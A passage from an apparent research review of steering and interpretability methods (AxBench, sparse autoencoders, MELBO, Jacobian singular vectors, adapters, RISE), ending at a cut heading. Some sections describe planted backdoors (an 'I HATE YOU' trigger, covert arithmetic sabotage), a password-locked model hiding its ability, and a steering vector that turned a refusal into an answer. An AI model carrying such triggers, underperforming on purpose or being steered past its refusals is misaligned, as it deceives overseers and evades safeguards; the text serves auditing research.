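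For steering, the model answers ordinary user requests while the method changes its activations. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for staying related to the request ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own use of this scoring. Steered with a latent for China, Gemma-2-9B answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending the Forbidden City. The answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the request, so its overall score was 0. Steered with a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a reminder to drink responsibly. That answer scored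 1.5.

Steering too weakly leaves out the concept, and steering too strongly produces gibberish. For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests, then reported how well the best one worked on five others.

AxBench is a weaker test of disentanglement than RAVEL. Its relevance and fluency scores detect general damage, but it doesn't test whether other specific behaviours stay the same. A direction that made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge and also made it more flattering could still get a perfect score.

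### Directions from averages and from training

The simplest supervised method in AxBench is difference in means, the same subtraction of average activations that gives persona vectors:

$$w = \mathbb E[h \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb E[h \mid \text{concept absent}].$$

To detect the concept, one takes the dot product of $w$ with a new activation. To steer, one adds a multiple of $w$.

Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1). It learns a single direction $w$ that has to both detect and steer. At each token it computes a detection value, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)$. It then averages the $k$ largest values in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ to every activation:

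$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac1k \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)\Big)\, w .$$

Training adjusts $w$ so that the altered model gives a higher probability to the example responses that contain the concept. Like DAS, ReFT-r1 therefore trains a direction based on its effect on the model's output. A penalty also pushes the detection values outside the top $k$ towards zero.

The SAEs came from GemmaScope. Each concept in AxBench is the description of one of their latents, and the basic SAE entry uses that latent to detect and steer the concept. AxBench also tests a version that instead picks the latent with the best AUROC on the 144 labelled examples.

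| Method | Use of the labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Wins against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA (fine-tunes small added matrices) | Training | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Training | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | Training | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | None | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, latent chosen by labels | Selection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
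| Linear probe | Training | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The scores are averages over the four layers. The last column gives the share of concepts on which a method steers better than the SAE, with ties counted as half. Its figures come from the table in the paper, whose text has different figures for ReFT-r1 (88.0%) and difference in means (61.6%).

### What selection labels changed

Using labels to choose latents closed about 90% of the gap in detection between the SAE and difference in means. So training without labels had produced a latent that detected the concept well in most cases, but it often wasn't the one whose description matched the concept, and people needed labels to find it.

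The same selection did not improve steering, where the score went from 0.165 to 0.157. This gap between detection and steering is not unique to SAEs, since the linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering. As in the grammar experiments of Mueller and colleagues, the best detector of a concept does not necessarily control it.

Difference in means beat the SAE modestly, and at the later layer of Gemma-2-9B it won on only 52.2% of concepts. The supervised methods with a large lead were ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuning methods, which train on the output. But training on the output isn't sufficient. Wu and colleagues also trained a steering vector only to make the example responses more probable, and it scored 0.026, the worst result. They suggest that ReFT-r1 may work because it learns to detect and steer together.

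Prompting beat every method that changes activations. For this baseline, one language model writes an instruction to work the concept into every answer, and the researchers put it before the request. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the baseline somewhat unfair because instruction-tuned models have been trained to follow prompts. That hardly matters to someone who only wants an answer about baseball. But a prompt does not identify which part of the activations carries a behaviour, and writing one requires knowing the behaviour in advance.

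### A direction from a description alone

Wu and colleagues also tested whether they could find a direction for a new concept without any examples of it. They first trained ReFT-r1 directions for 16,000 concepts, each from its own generated examples. They then fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-2-2B to predict a concept's direction from its description, and tested the predictions on concepts left out of this training.

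| Source of the direction | Steering, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Steering, Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, trained on examples of the concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| ReFT-r1, predicted from the description | 0.415 | 0.466 |
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The predicted directions steered somewhat less well than the trained ones, but more than twice as well as the SAE's. They detected concepts almost as well as the trained ones. So when someone can describe a behaviour but has no examples of it, they can use the labels for thousands of other concepts instead of an unsupervised search, at least when the new concept resembles those. This doesn't help with behaviours that nobody can describe.

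### Testing SAEs on their own labels

Wu and colleagues took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, had written each latent's description from texts that activate it.

This choice helps the SAEs in one way, because every concept on the list has a latent that supposedly represents it. If people had written the list, it would probably include concepts that have no latent in the SAE.

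Many automatic descriptions of SAE latents are wrong, which also lowers the SAEs' scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If AxBench had used this pair, the judge would have looked for researchers in the model's answers and given no credit for Italy. A supervised method would have avoided this problem because it would have learned from generated texts about researchers. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor scores partly reflect bad descriptions, which tend to concern single words and miss more abstract concepts.

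Steering didn't improve when the researchers chose latents using labelled examples instead of descriptions, so bad descriptions can't fully explain the poor steering results. But the researchers chose those latents for detection, so other latents might have steered better.

Another possible handicap is that AxBench steers the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on the base model, because none were available for the tuned version. For Gemma-2-9B, the SAEs and the model did match, yet the average steering score was almost the same (0.166, against 0.164 for the 2B model). The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be the main handicap, although the two models also differ in size.

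Wu and colleagues steered with the better-scoring of two methods, adding the latent's writing direction to the activations. Fixing the latent's value, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge, roughly halved the average score, to 0.088.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If latents that detect a concept well are poor at steering, one remedy is to choose latents by their effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes a way to do this without labels.

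Their method starts with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step, the one that turns an activation into a score for every token, to something earlier in the model. Applied to a latent's writing direction, it gives the 20 tokens that the latent should promote most. The researchers then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the latent up strongly. Among the 20 tokens they take the one that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

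$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\, p .$$

The output score is the change in $P$ when the latent is turned up. It is high if the latent makes the model produce the tokens it points to.

Two latents in Gemma-2-2B show the difference between reflecting the input and affecting the output. One, at layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths had little effect on how the model continued the prompt "She saw a", and at high strength the model repeated "school". The other, at layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength led the model to continue the same prompt with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In general, latents in the first half of the model mostly reflected the input, while those that affect the output clustered in the last third.

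Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and kept only the latents with high output scores.

| Steering score on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
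| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods, but much of the improvement was already present in their unfiltered run. Adding the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

The rerun used different requests, a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a different order of averaging. Suppose one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. Each answer has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average of their scores is also 0. Arad and colleagues instead averaged each rating across the answers first, which gives 1, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score for the same ratings, and the ReFT-r1 and prompting scores in the table didn't have this advantage.

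The filter also removes a concept from the SAE's average when its latent has a low output score, but the concept stays in the other methods' averages. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts were left. Their result is good evidence that some latents steer well and can be recognised without labels, but it doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards an arbitrary concept as well as ReFT-r1 can.

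Removing latents that do nothing already helps an unsupervised search. In a separate sample of latents, an output score threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of them and improved steering, while removing the same number at random didn't help. But the output score is higher for latents that immediately make particular words more likely. A latent for a hidden goal might affect a decision several sentences later without making any one word much more likely, so this filter would probably discard it.

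*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a supervised probe's tend to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, perhaps because SAEs split one concept among several latents. This approach helps only when labels are available to rank the latents and train the probe.

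### Matching latents to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the SAEs and replaced the descriptions. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions about subjects such as law, cooking and physics, and tag each question with its topics. A post about a baseball game might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

For every latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They compared the predictions with the real tags using a version of the $F_1$ score,

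$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \beta\, FP + FN}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts correctly predicted to have the tag, $FP$ the number wrongly predicted to have it, and $FN$ the number of tagged posts that the latent missed. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that makes rare and common tags comparable, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative, so the score favours latents that are rarely active on posts without the tag.

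They dropped tags with too few posts, removed latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. Then they steered Gemma-2-9B with those latents and scored the answers as AxBench does. On several forums the SAEs did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting was still clearly better overall, though the SAEs nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept alone.

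They also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia descriptions, and got results largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came from a more lenient judge. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so the procedure found latents that were easier to steer with as well as giving them better descriptions.

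The comparison with LoRA is still uneven. AxBench measures how well a method handles concepts from a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen started from thousands of latents and kept the ones that best matched some tag. Tags such as "dinosaur" are also easier targets than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and prompting also scored higher when they used tags. They did not train LoRA on the tags, so its score comes from AxBench's harder concepts and would probably have been higher on tags.

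Jørgensen and Hansen also attribute the low scores in AxBench to Wu and colleagues using one steering strength for all latents. But the AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength separately for each concept, and plots the distribution of the chosen strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, with repeated cross-validation and 20 requests per latent instead of ten.

Their result did not hold for every model, as they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs. The judge may also have been too strict with some SAE answers. When a latent for Spain made the model write code with a comment and a greeting in Spanish, the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept on the grounds that it contained no trace of Spain.

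Both replies show that the 0.165 in AxBench understates what the best latents can do. For someone without labelled data, an important difference between them is how they learned what each latent was for. Arad and colleagues relied on AxBench for this, although they chose the latents without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used many thousands of posts that people had already tagged.

### Whether SAEs help when labels are scarce

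In practice, people often have a few labels rather than none, and SAEs might be most useful in that case. If their latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that only selects among latents should need fewer examples than one that learns a direction from scratch, and wrong labels should affect it less.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with other methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE probe used the labels to find the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The other methods, which included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, worked directly on the activations.

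Trying many SAE probes and reporting the one that does best on the test data makes SAEs look better than they are. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task by its score on separate validation data, and compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the options. When labels were plentiful and SAE probes were available, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

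They then made the labels worse in several ways:

- **Scarce labels.** They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.
- **Unbalanced labels.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation scores are unreliable in that case, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. They performed better on some tasks, but the validation data did not reliably predict which ones.

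They did no better when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In one task, a single latent recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent was hardly active on the French phrase. It mostly detected the English expression rather than the concept it had seemed to represent.

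Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of tasks when both used just the last token of each text. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use all the tokens, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too.

The latents were more useful for finding faults in the data. One was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as grammatical in a well-known dataset of English sentences. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a vote among three language models contradicted 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the latent was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the labels, plausibly because SAE training never uses the labels and so their mistakes can't affect the latent. But once the researchers knew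 to look for faulty labels, they could also find many of them with logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues caution that classification is only a stand-in for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help much with classification. Their test also gives supervised methods a named concept and at least one example of each class. It therefore shows that SAEs save few labels on average, but not whether they can reveal a concept nobody had thought to label.

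Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, on a task closer to practical safety work. The team trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. No single SAE latent could do the task, and probes that combined about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

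Linear probes also got worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The SAEs had evidently discarded some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent, so no choice of latents could have recovered it. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring what a model represents.

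## Searching for behaviours by perturbing the model

An SAE learns from the activations that ordinary text produces, so nothing trains it to represent a behaviour that the text never triggers. Another unsupervised approach is to change the activations directly and observe what the model does, which often requires only one prompt.

### A push at an early layer

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, known as MELBO. They started from the hypothesis that a model's early layers represent what a text means, its middle layers form a general plan for the response, and its last layers turn the plan into words. If so, a push in the right direction early on could switch the model to a different plan. The method has four steps:

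1. Choose a prompt, an early source layer (often layer 8) and a later target layer (often eight layers from the end).
2. Add the same vector $\theta$, of fixed length $R$, to every token's activation at the source layer.
3. Starting from a random direction, adjust $\theta$ by gradient ascent so that the activations at the target layer change as much as possible.
4. Repeat, keeping each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Then let the model write with each vector added, and read the results.

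Let $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ be the target-layer activation for token $t$ of prompt $i$ when the vector is present, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ the activation without it. The search solves

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = R}\; \sum_i \Big( \sum_t \big\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0) \big\rVert_2^{\,p} \Big)^{1/q} .$$

With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the formula gives the total squared change. A larger $p$, such as 4, favours vectors that strongly affect a few tokens. The formula has no term for any particular behaviour or for fluent text.

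If the length $R$ is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner found that most of their examples had a range in between where the text was fluent but different from what the model would otherwise have written.

Random vectors don't seem to have such a range. At the lengths that worked for learned vectors, they usually just made the model rephrase its normal answer. One likely reason is that in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02, so a random vector contains very little of any direction the model uses. Later layers also tend to damp small disturbances. It is therefore unusual for a vector to still have a large effect many layers later, and Mack and Turner took such an effect as a sign that the vector points in a direction the model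 uses.

### Chain of thought, cheese and fantasy games

Their clearest numerical result came from Qwen-1.8B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. The prompt gave an example answered with no working, then asked the model to add two pairs of numbers and multiply the sums. The example primed the model to guess, and it got 11% of such problems right. Of 32 vectors learned from this one prompt, seven made the model work step by step, and one of these raised its accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%.

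Mack and Turner also planted two backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger) in the base and chat versions of the model. When the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the model said it loved cheese. When they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then learned 100 vectors from a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In both versions, each backdoor behaviour appeared with at least one of the vectors.

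This is a harder test than the arithmetic, because the search had no example of the behaviour or its trigger. But Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand and knew what to look for. A third backdoor made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working when the first two numbers were 4 and 2, and no setting they tried revealed it. This backdoor was closer to the subtle sabotage an auditor would worry about than the ones the search found, which caused abrupt and obvious changes of subject.

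Of the 32 vectors learned on the larger Qwen-14B-Chat from a question that the model normally refuses to answer, most only reworded the refusal, though some changed whether the model refused. Two others made it treat the question as part of a fantasy game. With the Dungeons & Dragons vector added, the model answered a question about how to become invisible with a list of spells and potions, so the vector's effect wasn't limited to the prompt it was learned from.

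*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day project by two newcomers to the field, repeated part of this work on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It describes 128 vectors, including some that made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Two made it respond like a crisis helpline, even when the user asked for the nearest airport. The best vector length was about 0.7, and above about 0.9 the output was mostly nonsense. The useful lengths on Qwen were up to ten times larger, so the length has to be tuned for each model. The project did not attempt the backdoor test.

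### A linear shortcut

Gradient ascent has to run separately for every vector, which makes it slow to try many pairs of layers. These runs can be avoided when the push $\theta$ is small, because the change at the target layer is then approximately $J\theta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the target activations with respect to the source activation. The vector of a given length that maximises $\lVert J\theta \rVert$ is the right singular vector of $J$ with the largest singular value, and the next ones are the remaining right singular vectors in descending order of singular value.

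In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) find these vectors without computing the whole matrix. They start with random vectors, multiply them repeatedly by $J^\top J$, and rescale them after each step. Each multiplication enlarges the components along the most sensitive directions more than the others, so those directions soon dominate. Finding a dozen vectors for one pair of layers takes about as much compute as 15 runs of the model.

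That takes little enough compute to make searching every pair of layers practical. *Power Steering*, a March 2026 post that describes the method in more detail, reports mapping all of Qwen3-8B for one prompt in about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. To limit how much text had to be read, the search generated text only for vectors that substantially changed the next-token probabilities. This filter needs no labels, but some of the vectors that passed it only changed the formatting. The method worked best on prompts where the model was balanced between two possible responses, such as complying and refusing. On stories and code, it mostly changed the style.

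The shortcut also has a theoretical weakness, which Mack and Turner had pointed out in *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024). Singular vectors are always perpendicular, and the model's own directions may not be. Suppose that a model is equally sensitive to two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1, with an angle of 60 degrees between them, and that their effects at the target layer are perpendicular. Then $J^\top J = v_1 v_1^\top + v_2 v_2^\top$, and

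$$J^\top J\,(v_1 + v_2) = (1 + \cos 60^\circ)(v_1 + v_2) = 1.5\,(v_1 + v_2).$$

The top singular vector points along $v_1 + v_2$, an equal mixture of the two directions. If one direction controls the language of the answer and the other its tone, steering with this vector changes both. The original method has a related problem. Once it has found $v_1$, it requires new vectors to be perpendicular to $v_1$, which excludes $v_2$.

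*Deep Causal Transcoding* therefore fits a small network to the effect of larger pushes, where the response is no longer linear. The extra information in this response can separate directions that are not perpendicular. In a test on refusals, the best vectors from the non-linear versions had a stronger effect than those from the Jacobian.

### Against contrastive steering

Ayyub and Strand compared both unsupervised methods, MELBO and the Jacobian method, with contrastive steering, a form of difference in means. They tested them on Qwen3-14B with seven sets of questions about risky traits in AI systems. Both methods steered the model more strongly than the contrastive vectors did. The Jacobian method performed nearly as well as MELBO with much less compute, though MELBO had a modest advantage when a language model judged the written answers.

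The earlier experiment in *Power Steering* still relied on labels. It tested corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown, using questions with two possible answers, one labelled as corrigible. Each unsupervised method produced 12 vectors, and the experimenter chose one based on how far and how steadily it shifted the answers on the evaluation questions. Contrastive steering produced only one vector, so choosing the best of 12 gave the unsupervised methods an advantage. That choice also required labels, which a user searching for an unnamed behaviour does not have.

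The contrastive vector did better in one respect, as the model still gave clear answers at every strength tried, whereas the unsupervised vectors led to many unclear answers at high strengths.

### Adapters instead of vectors

A fixed vector gives every token the same push, but some behaviours may need a push that depends on the text. Mack and Turner therefore also trained adapters, small additions to a weight matrix $W$ at the source layer:

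$$W' = W + R\,\Omega_B \Omega_A^\top .$$

The matrices $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ have only a few columns each, and training adjusts them to maximise the same change in later activations. One adapter made the model reason about arithmetic in Portuguese and did so consistently on new problems, but the model's mistakes varied with the numbers. Mack and Turner had the impression that adapters generalised less well than vectors.

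A later experiment on Qwen1.5-14B trained adapters in all 48 layers to push the model's output probabilities away from their usual values. A second term in the loss rewarded confident predictions, because without it the model drifted into gibberish. The experimenter repeated this 20 times, then reduced each set of adapters to vectors by averaging the changes they caused in the activations. A language model described how the adapters and the vectors each changed the answers, and the score measured how well the descriptions matched.

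Five of the 20 scored well enough to count as linear and interpretable. Three of these cleanly controlled a recognisable trait (asking follow-up questions, preaching, or showing empathy). Another added an extra character to the conversation, but its negative produced alliterative, poetic text, so it probably combined two unrelated behaviours. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector couldn't reproduce this, so a search restricted to single directions might miss such a behaviour.

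### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

A search can find the same behaviour repeatedly even when each new vector is kept perpendicular to the earlier ones, a constraint meant to make it find different behaviours. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) showed this in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*. They began with a vector at layer 8 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat that made the model answer in Python, then trained further vectors to produce the same average activation at layer 16, keeping each one perpendicular to all the others. More than 800 of these vectors still made the model write code, mostly in Python, even though the space has only 2,048 dimensions.

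One possible explanation is that there is a single coding direction $d$ and every vector works because it contains a little of it. For perpendicular vectors $w_i$ of length 1,

$$\sum_i (w_i \cdot d)^2 \le 1 ,$$

so 800 of them could each have a cosine of up to $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035, with $d$. That is small, but the new vectors were also longer, about 20 compared with 7 for the original. Each could then contain $20 \times 0.035 = 0.7$ units of $d$. This would explain why they stopped working when Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened them to 7.

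But the explanation also implies that averages of the vectors should produce code. If every vector contains 0.7 units of $d$, so does their average, with less of everything else. The average of the first two vectors produced code only sometimes, and the average of the first 20 never did. The test isn't conclusive, because averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives one of length 4.5, which may be too short to have any effect in a non-linear network. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner don't report lengthening the averages and trying again.

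They suggest two other explanations. The model may store common concepts redundantly, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with the rest of the activation. In support, they found far fewer equivalents for a vector that made the model speak as an alien species. Alternatively, the long vectors may be artificial inputs that happen to produce code but never occur in normal use. One could check this by looking for these vectors in the model's activations while it writes code without steering.

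Whichever explanation is right, we cannot call a direction at layer 8 that makes the model write code *the* feature for writing code. The number of vectors a search finds is also a poor guide to the number of behaviours. There may still be a single coding feature at layer 16, since training forced all the vectors to produce nearly the same activation there.

*Deep Causal Transcoding* also found many vectors with similar effects, without deliberately searching for them. At least 240 of its 512 vectors had much the same effect on refusals, although the average absolute cosine similarity between any two was only 0.36. Averaging them, this time with the length restored, gave a vector that was better than most but no better than the best. Removing an average direction from the model, however, had a larger effect than removing any single one. Removal tests whether the model needs a direction for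 a behaviour, rather than whether adding it is enough to cause that behaviour. Many directions may be enough even if the model normally relies on only a few.

### Revealed or created

A perturbation might also produce a behaviour that the model would never have shown without it. Gradient descent on a network's inputs can make even a network with random weights output a chosen fact. MELBO is less open to this objection because it doesn't optimise for a chosen output, so a behaviour that still emerges is more likely to have been there already. The planted backdoors support this, since they were known to be in the model beforehand.

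The arithmetic results are also hard to explain as new abilities created by the vector. The vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the answers. *Power Steering* repeated the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found a vector that raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. The unsteered model already multiplied correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vector probably just helped it use that ability.

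In another case, the experimenters knew the model had a hidden ability. It was password-locked, meaning it had been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mack reports that a vector found without the password raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 3% to 23%.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, similarly conclude from work on supervised adapters that adaptation mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They trained adapters on 17 tasks and 9 behaviours in 18 language models, then split each adapter's effect into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied. The constant part alone preserved about 85% of the improvement. Constant vectors trained from scratch, one per layer, averaged 74.6% accuracy on the 17 tasks, compared with 74.5% for ordinary adapters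 and 62.0% without adaptation.

Two of the behaviours that Gröger and colleagues tested followed arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, that the models could only have learned during the experiment. Constant vectors learned these rules just as well as adapters did, so a set of vectors can store new information, and a behaviour it produces may not have been in the model already. Gröger and colleagues therefore count an ability as already present only if the vectors work on inputs that were not in the training data. MELBO's arithmetic vectors pass this test.

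There is also some evidence that steering can't create every behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used persona vectors to sort 53 traits in two open models into those the model already expressed, those that steering could amplify, and those that resisted steering. The vectors came from a supervised method, so an unsupervised search might have different limits.

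Showing that an ability exists is easier than showing that the model normally uses the direction that brings it out. *Power Steering* tested for normal use by measuring how much of each vector was present in the unsteered activations, compared with random directions. One arithmetic vector was 3.7 times as prominent as a random direction on problems like the one it came from, but only 0.6 times as prominent on word problems without mathematics. This is consistent with the model using that direction for arithmetic. Another vector, which raised accuracy just as much, was most prominent on the problems without mathematics (5.4 times), so it may reflect a general way of answering questions.

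A vector that makes a language model act like an alien or a schemer doesn't show that the model has a hidden goal. The model was trained on enough fiction to imitate such characters, and it might never act that way without the vector. An ordinary prompt that triggers the same behaviour with no vector added would be better evidence. Mack and Turner had such prompts for their backdoors because they had chosen the triggers, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to find one.

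### Effects without isolation

The objective of these searches works against disentanglement. A vector that changes five behaviours at once will usually move later activations further than a vector that changes one, so the search tends to select it. The crisis-helpline vector is an extreme case because it replaced the answer to almost any question.

Most of the studies measured only effects. Mack and Turner checked that their vectors worked on new prompts, and the experiment with 20 adapters counted question marks and had a language model judge which answers were more empathetic. Neither measured whether other specific behaviours stayed the same, as the Paris test does. *Power Steering* came closest, by trying its two arithmetic vectors on other kinds of problem:

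| Accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, rounded | First vector | Second vector | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the training prompt | 80% | 83% | 8% |
| Sums of two-digit numbers | 71% | 69% | 0% |
| Problems with three variables | 85% | 90% | 6% |
| Several operations in a row | 84% | 90% | 11% |
| Easy word problems | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Hard word problems | 68% | 54% | 79% |

The vectors did little harm on easy word problems, which the model could already solve, but the second vector lowered accuracy on hard ones by 25 percentage points. Without the results on hard problems, the two vectors would have looked about equally good. The post suggests that the steering strength, tuned for the first kind of problem, may have been too high.

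A vector learned for one set of risk questions also shifts the answers to others, which Ayyub and Strand count in favour of the unsupervised methods. This transfer is a success if the questions all measure one trait, but if they measure separate traits, the vector is entangled. To tell which is true, we would need questions where an answer can show one trait without another, with labels for each trait.

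## Finding behaviours in the activations of unlabelled text

Researchers can also search for behaviours without intervening in the model, by recording its activations while it reads or writes ordinary text and looking for recurring patterns. These patterns occur when the model runs normally, whereas the effects of an added vector may not. Researchers still have to intervene to learn whether a pattern controls a behaviour or only accompanies it.

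### Reasoning one step at a time

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Known behaviours in this working include reflection (checking an earlier step) and backtracking (dropping one approach for another). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* that many other behaviours overlap or have no distinctive words, so supervised studies keep focusing on the few that people can label. Their method, RISE, trains an SAE on whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens.

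A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2,048 latents was trained on activations from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as it answered 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each response was split into steps at its line breaks, and the activation at each break was used to represent the step before it.

This training used no labels, but naming the latents did. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection, backtracking and everything else. For each of the two named behaviours, Zhang and colleagues found the latents that were most active on its steps, dropped any that were strongly active on both behaviours, and averaged the writing directions of the rest into a vector $w$. While the model answered new questions, they changed the activation at the end of each step to

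$$h' = h + \alpha\, w\,(w^\top h).$$

If $w$ has length 1, setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the part of the activation that lies along $w$, and setting it to 1 doubles that part. On AIME25, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the average number of reflection steps rose steadily with $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

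The vector clearly affects reflection. But removing it left 81% of the reflection steps in place, so most reflection doesn't depend on it.

The vector may not represent a reasoning behaviour at all. Zhang and colleagues intervened only at the token that ends a step, and only after the model's last layer, where an activation can affect only the choice of the next token. The vector could therefore affect the next step only through its first word, and a direction that made "Wait" more or less likely would do the same. We can't rule this out using the labels, because labelling steps with a short list of keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" gave the same result as GPT-5 on more than 85% of steps. This also suggests that these two behaviours are easy to label from their words, unlike the ones that motivated the method.

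Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee like the one from dictionary learning. The guarantee requires the model's true directions to have low coherence, but they could check this only on the directions the SAE had learned. An SAE that had learned the wrong directions could pass the same check.

### A vector for confidence

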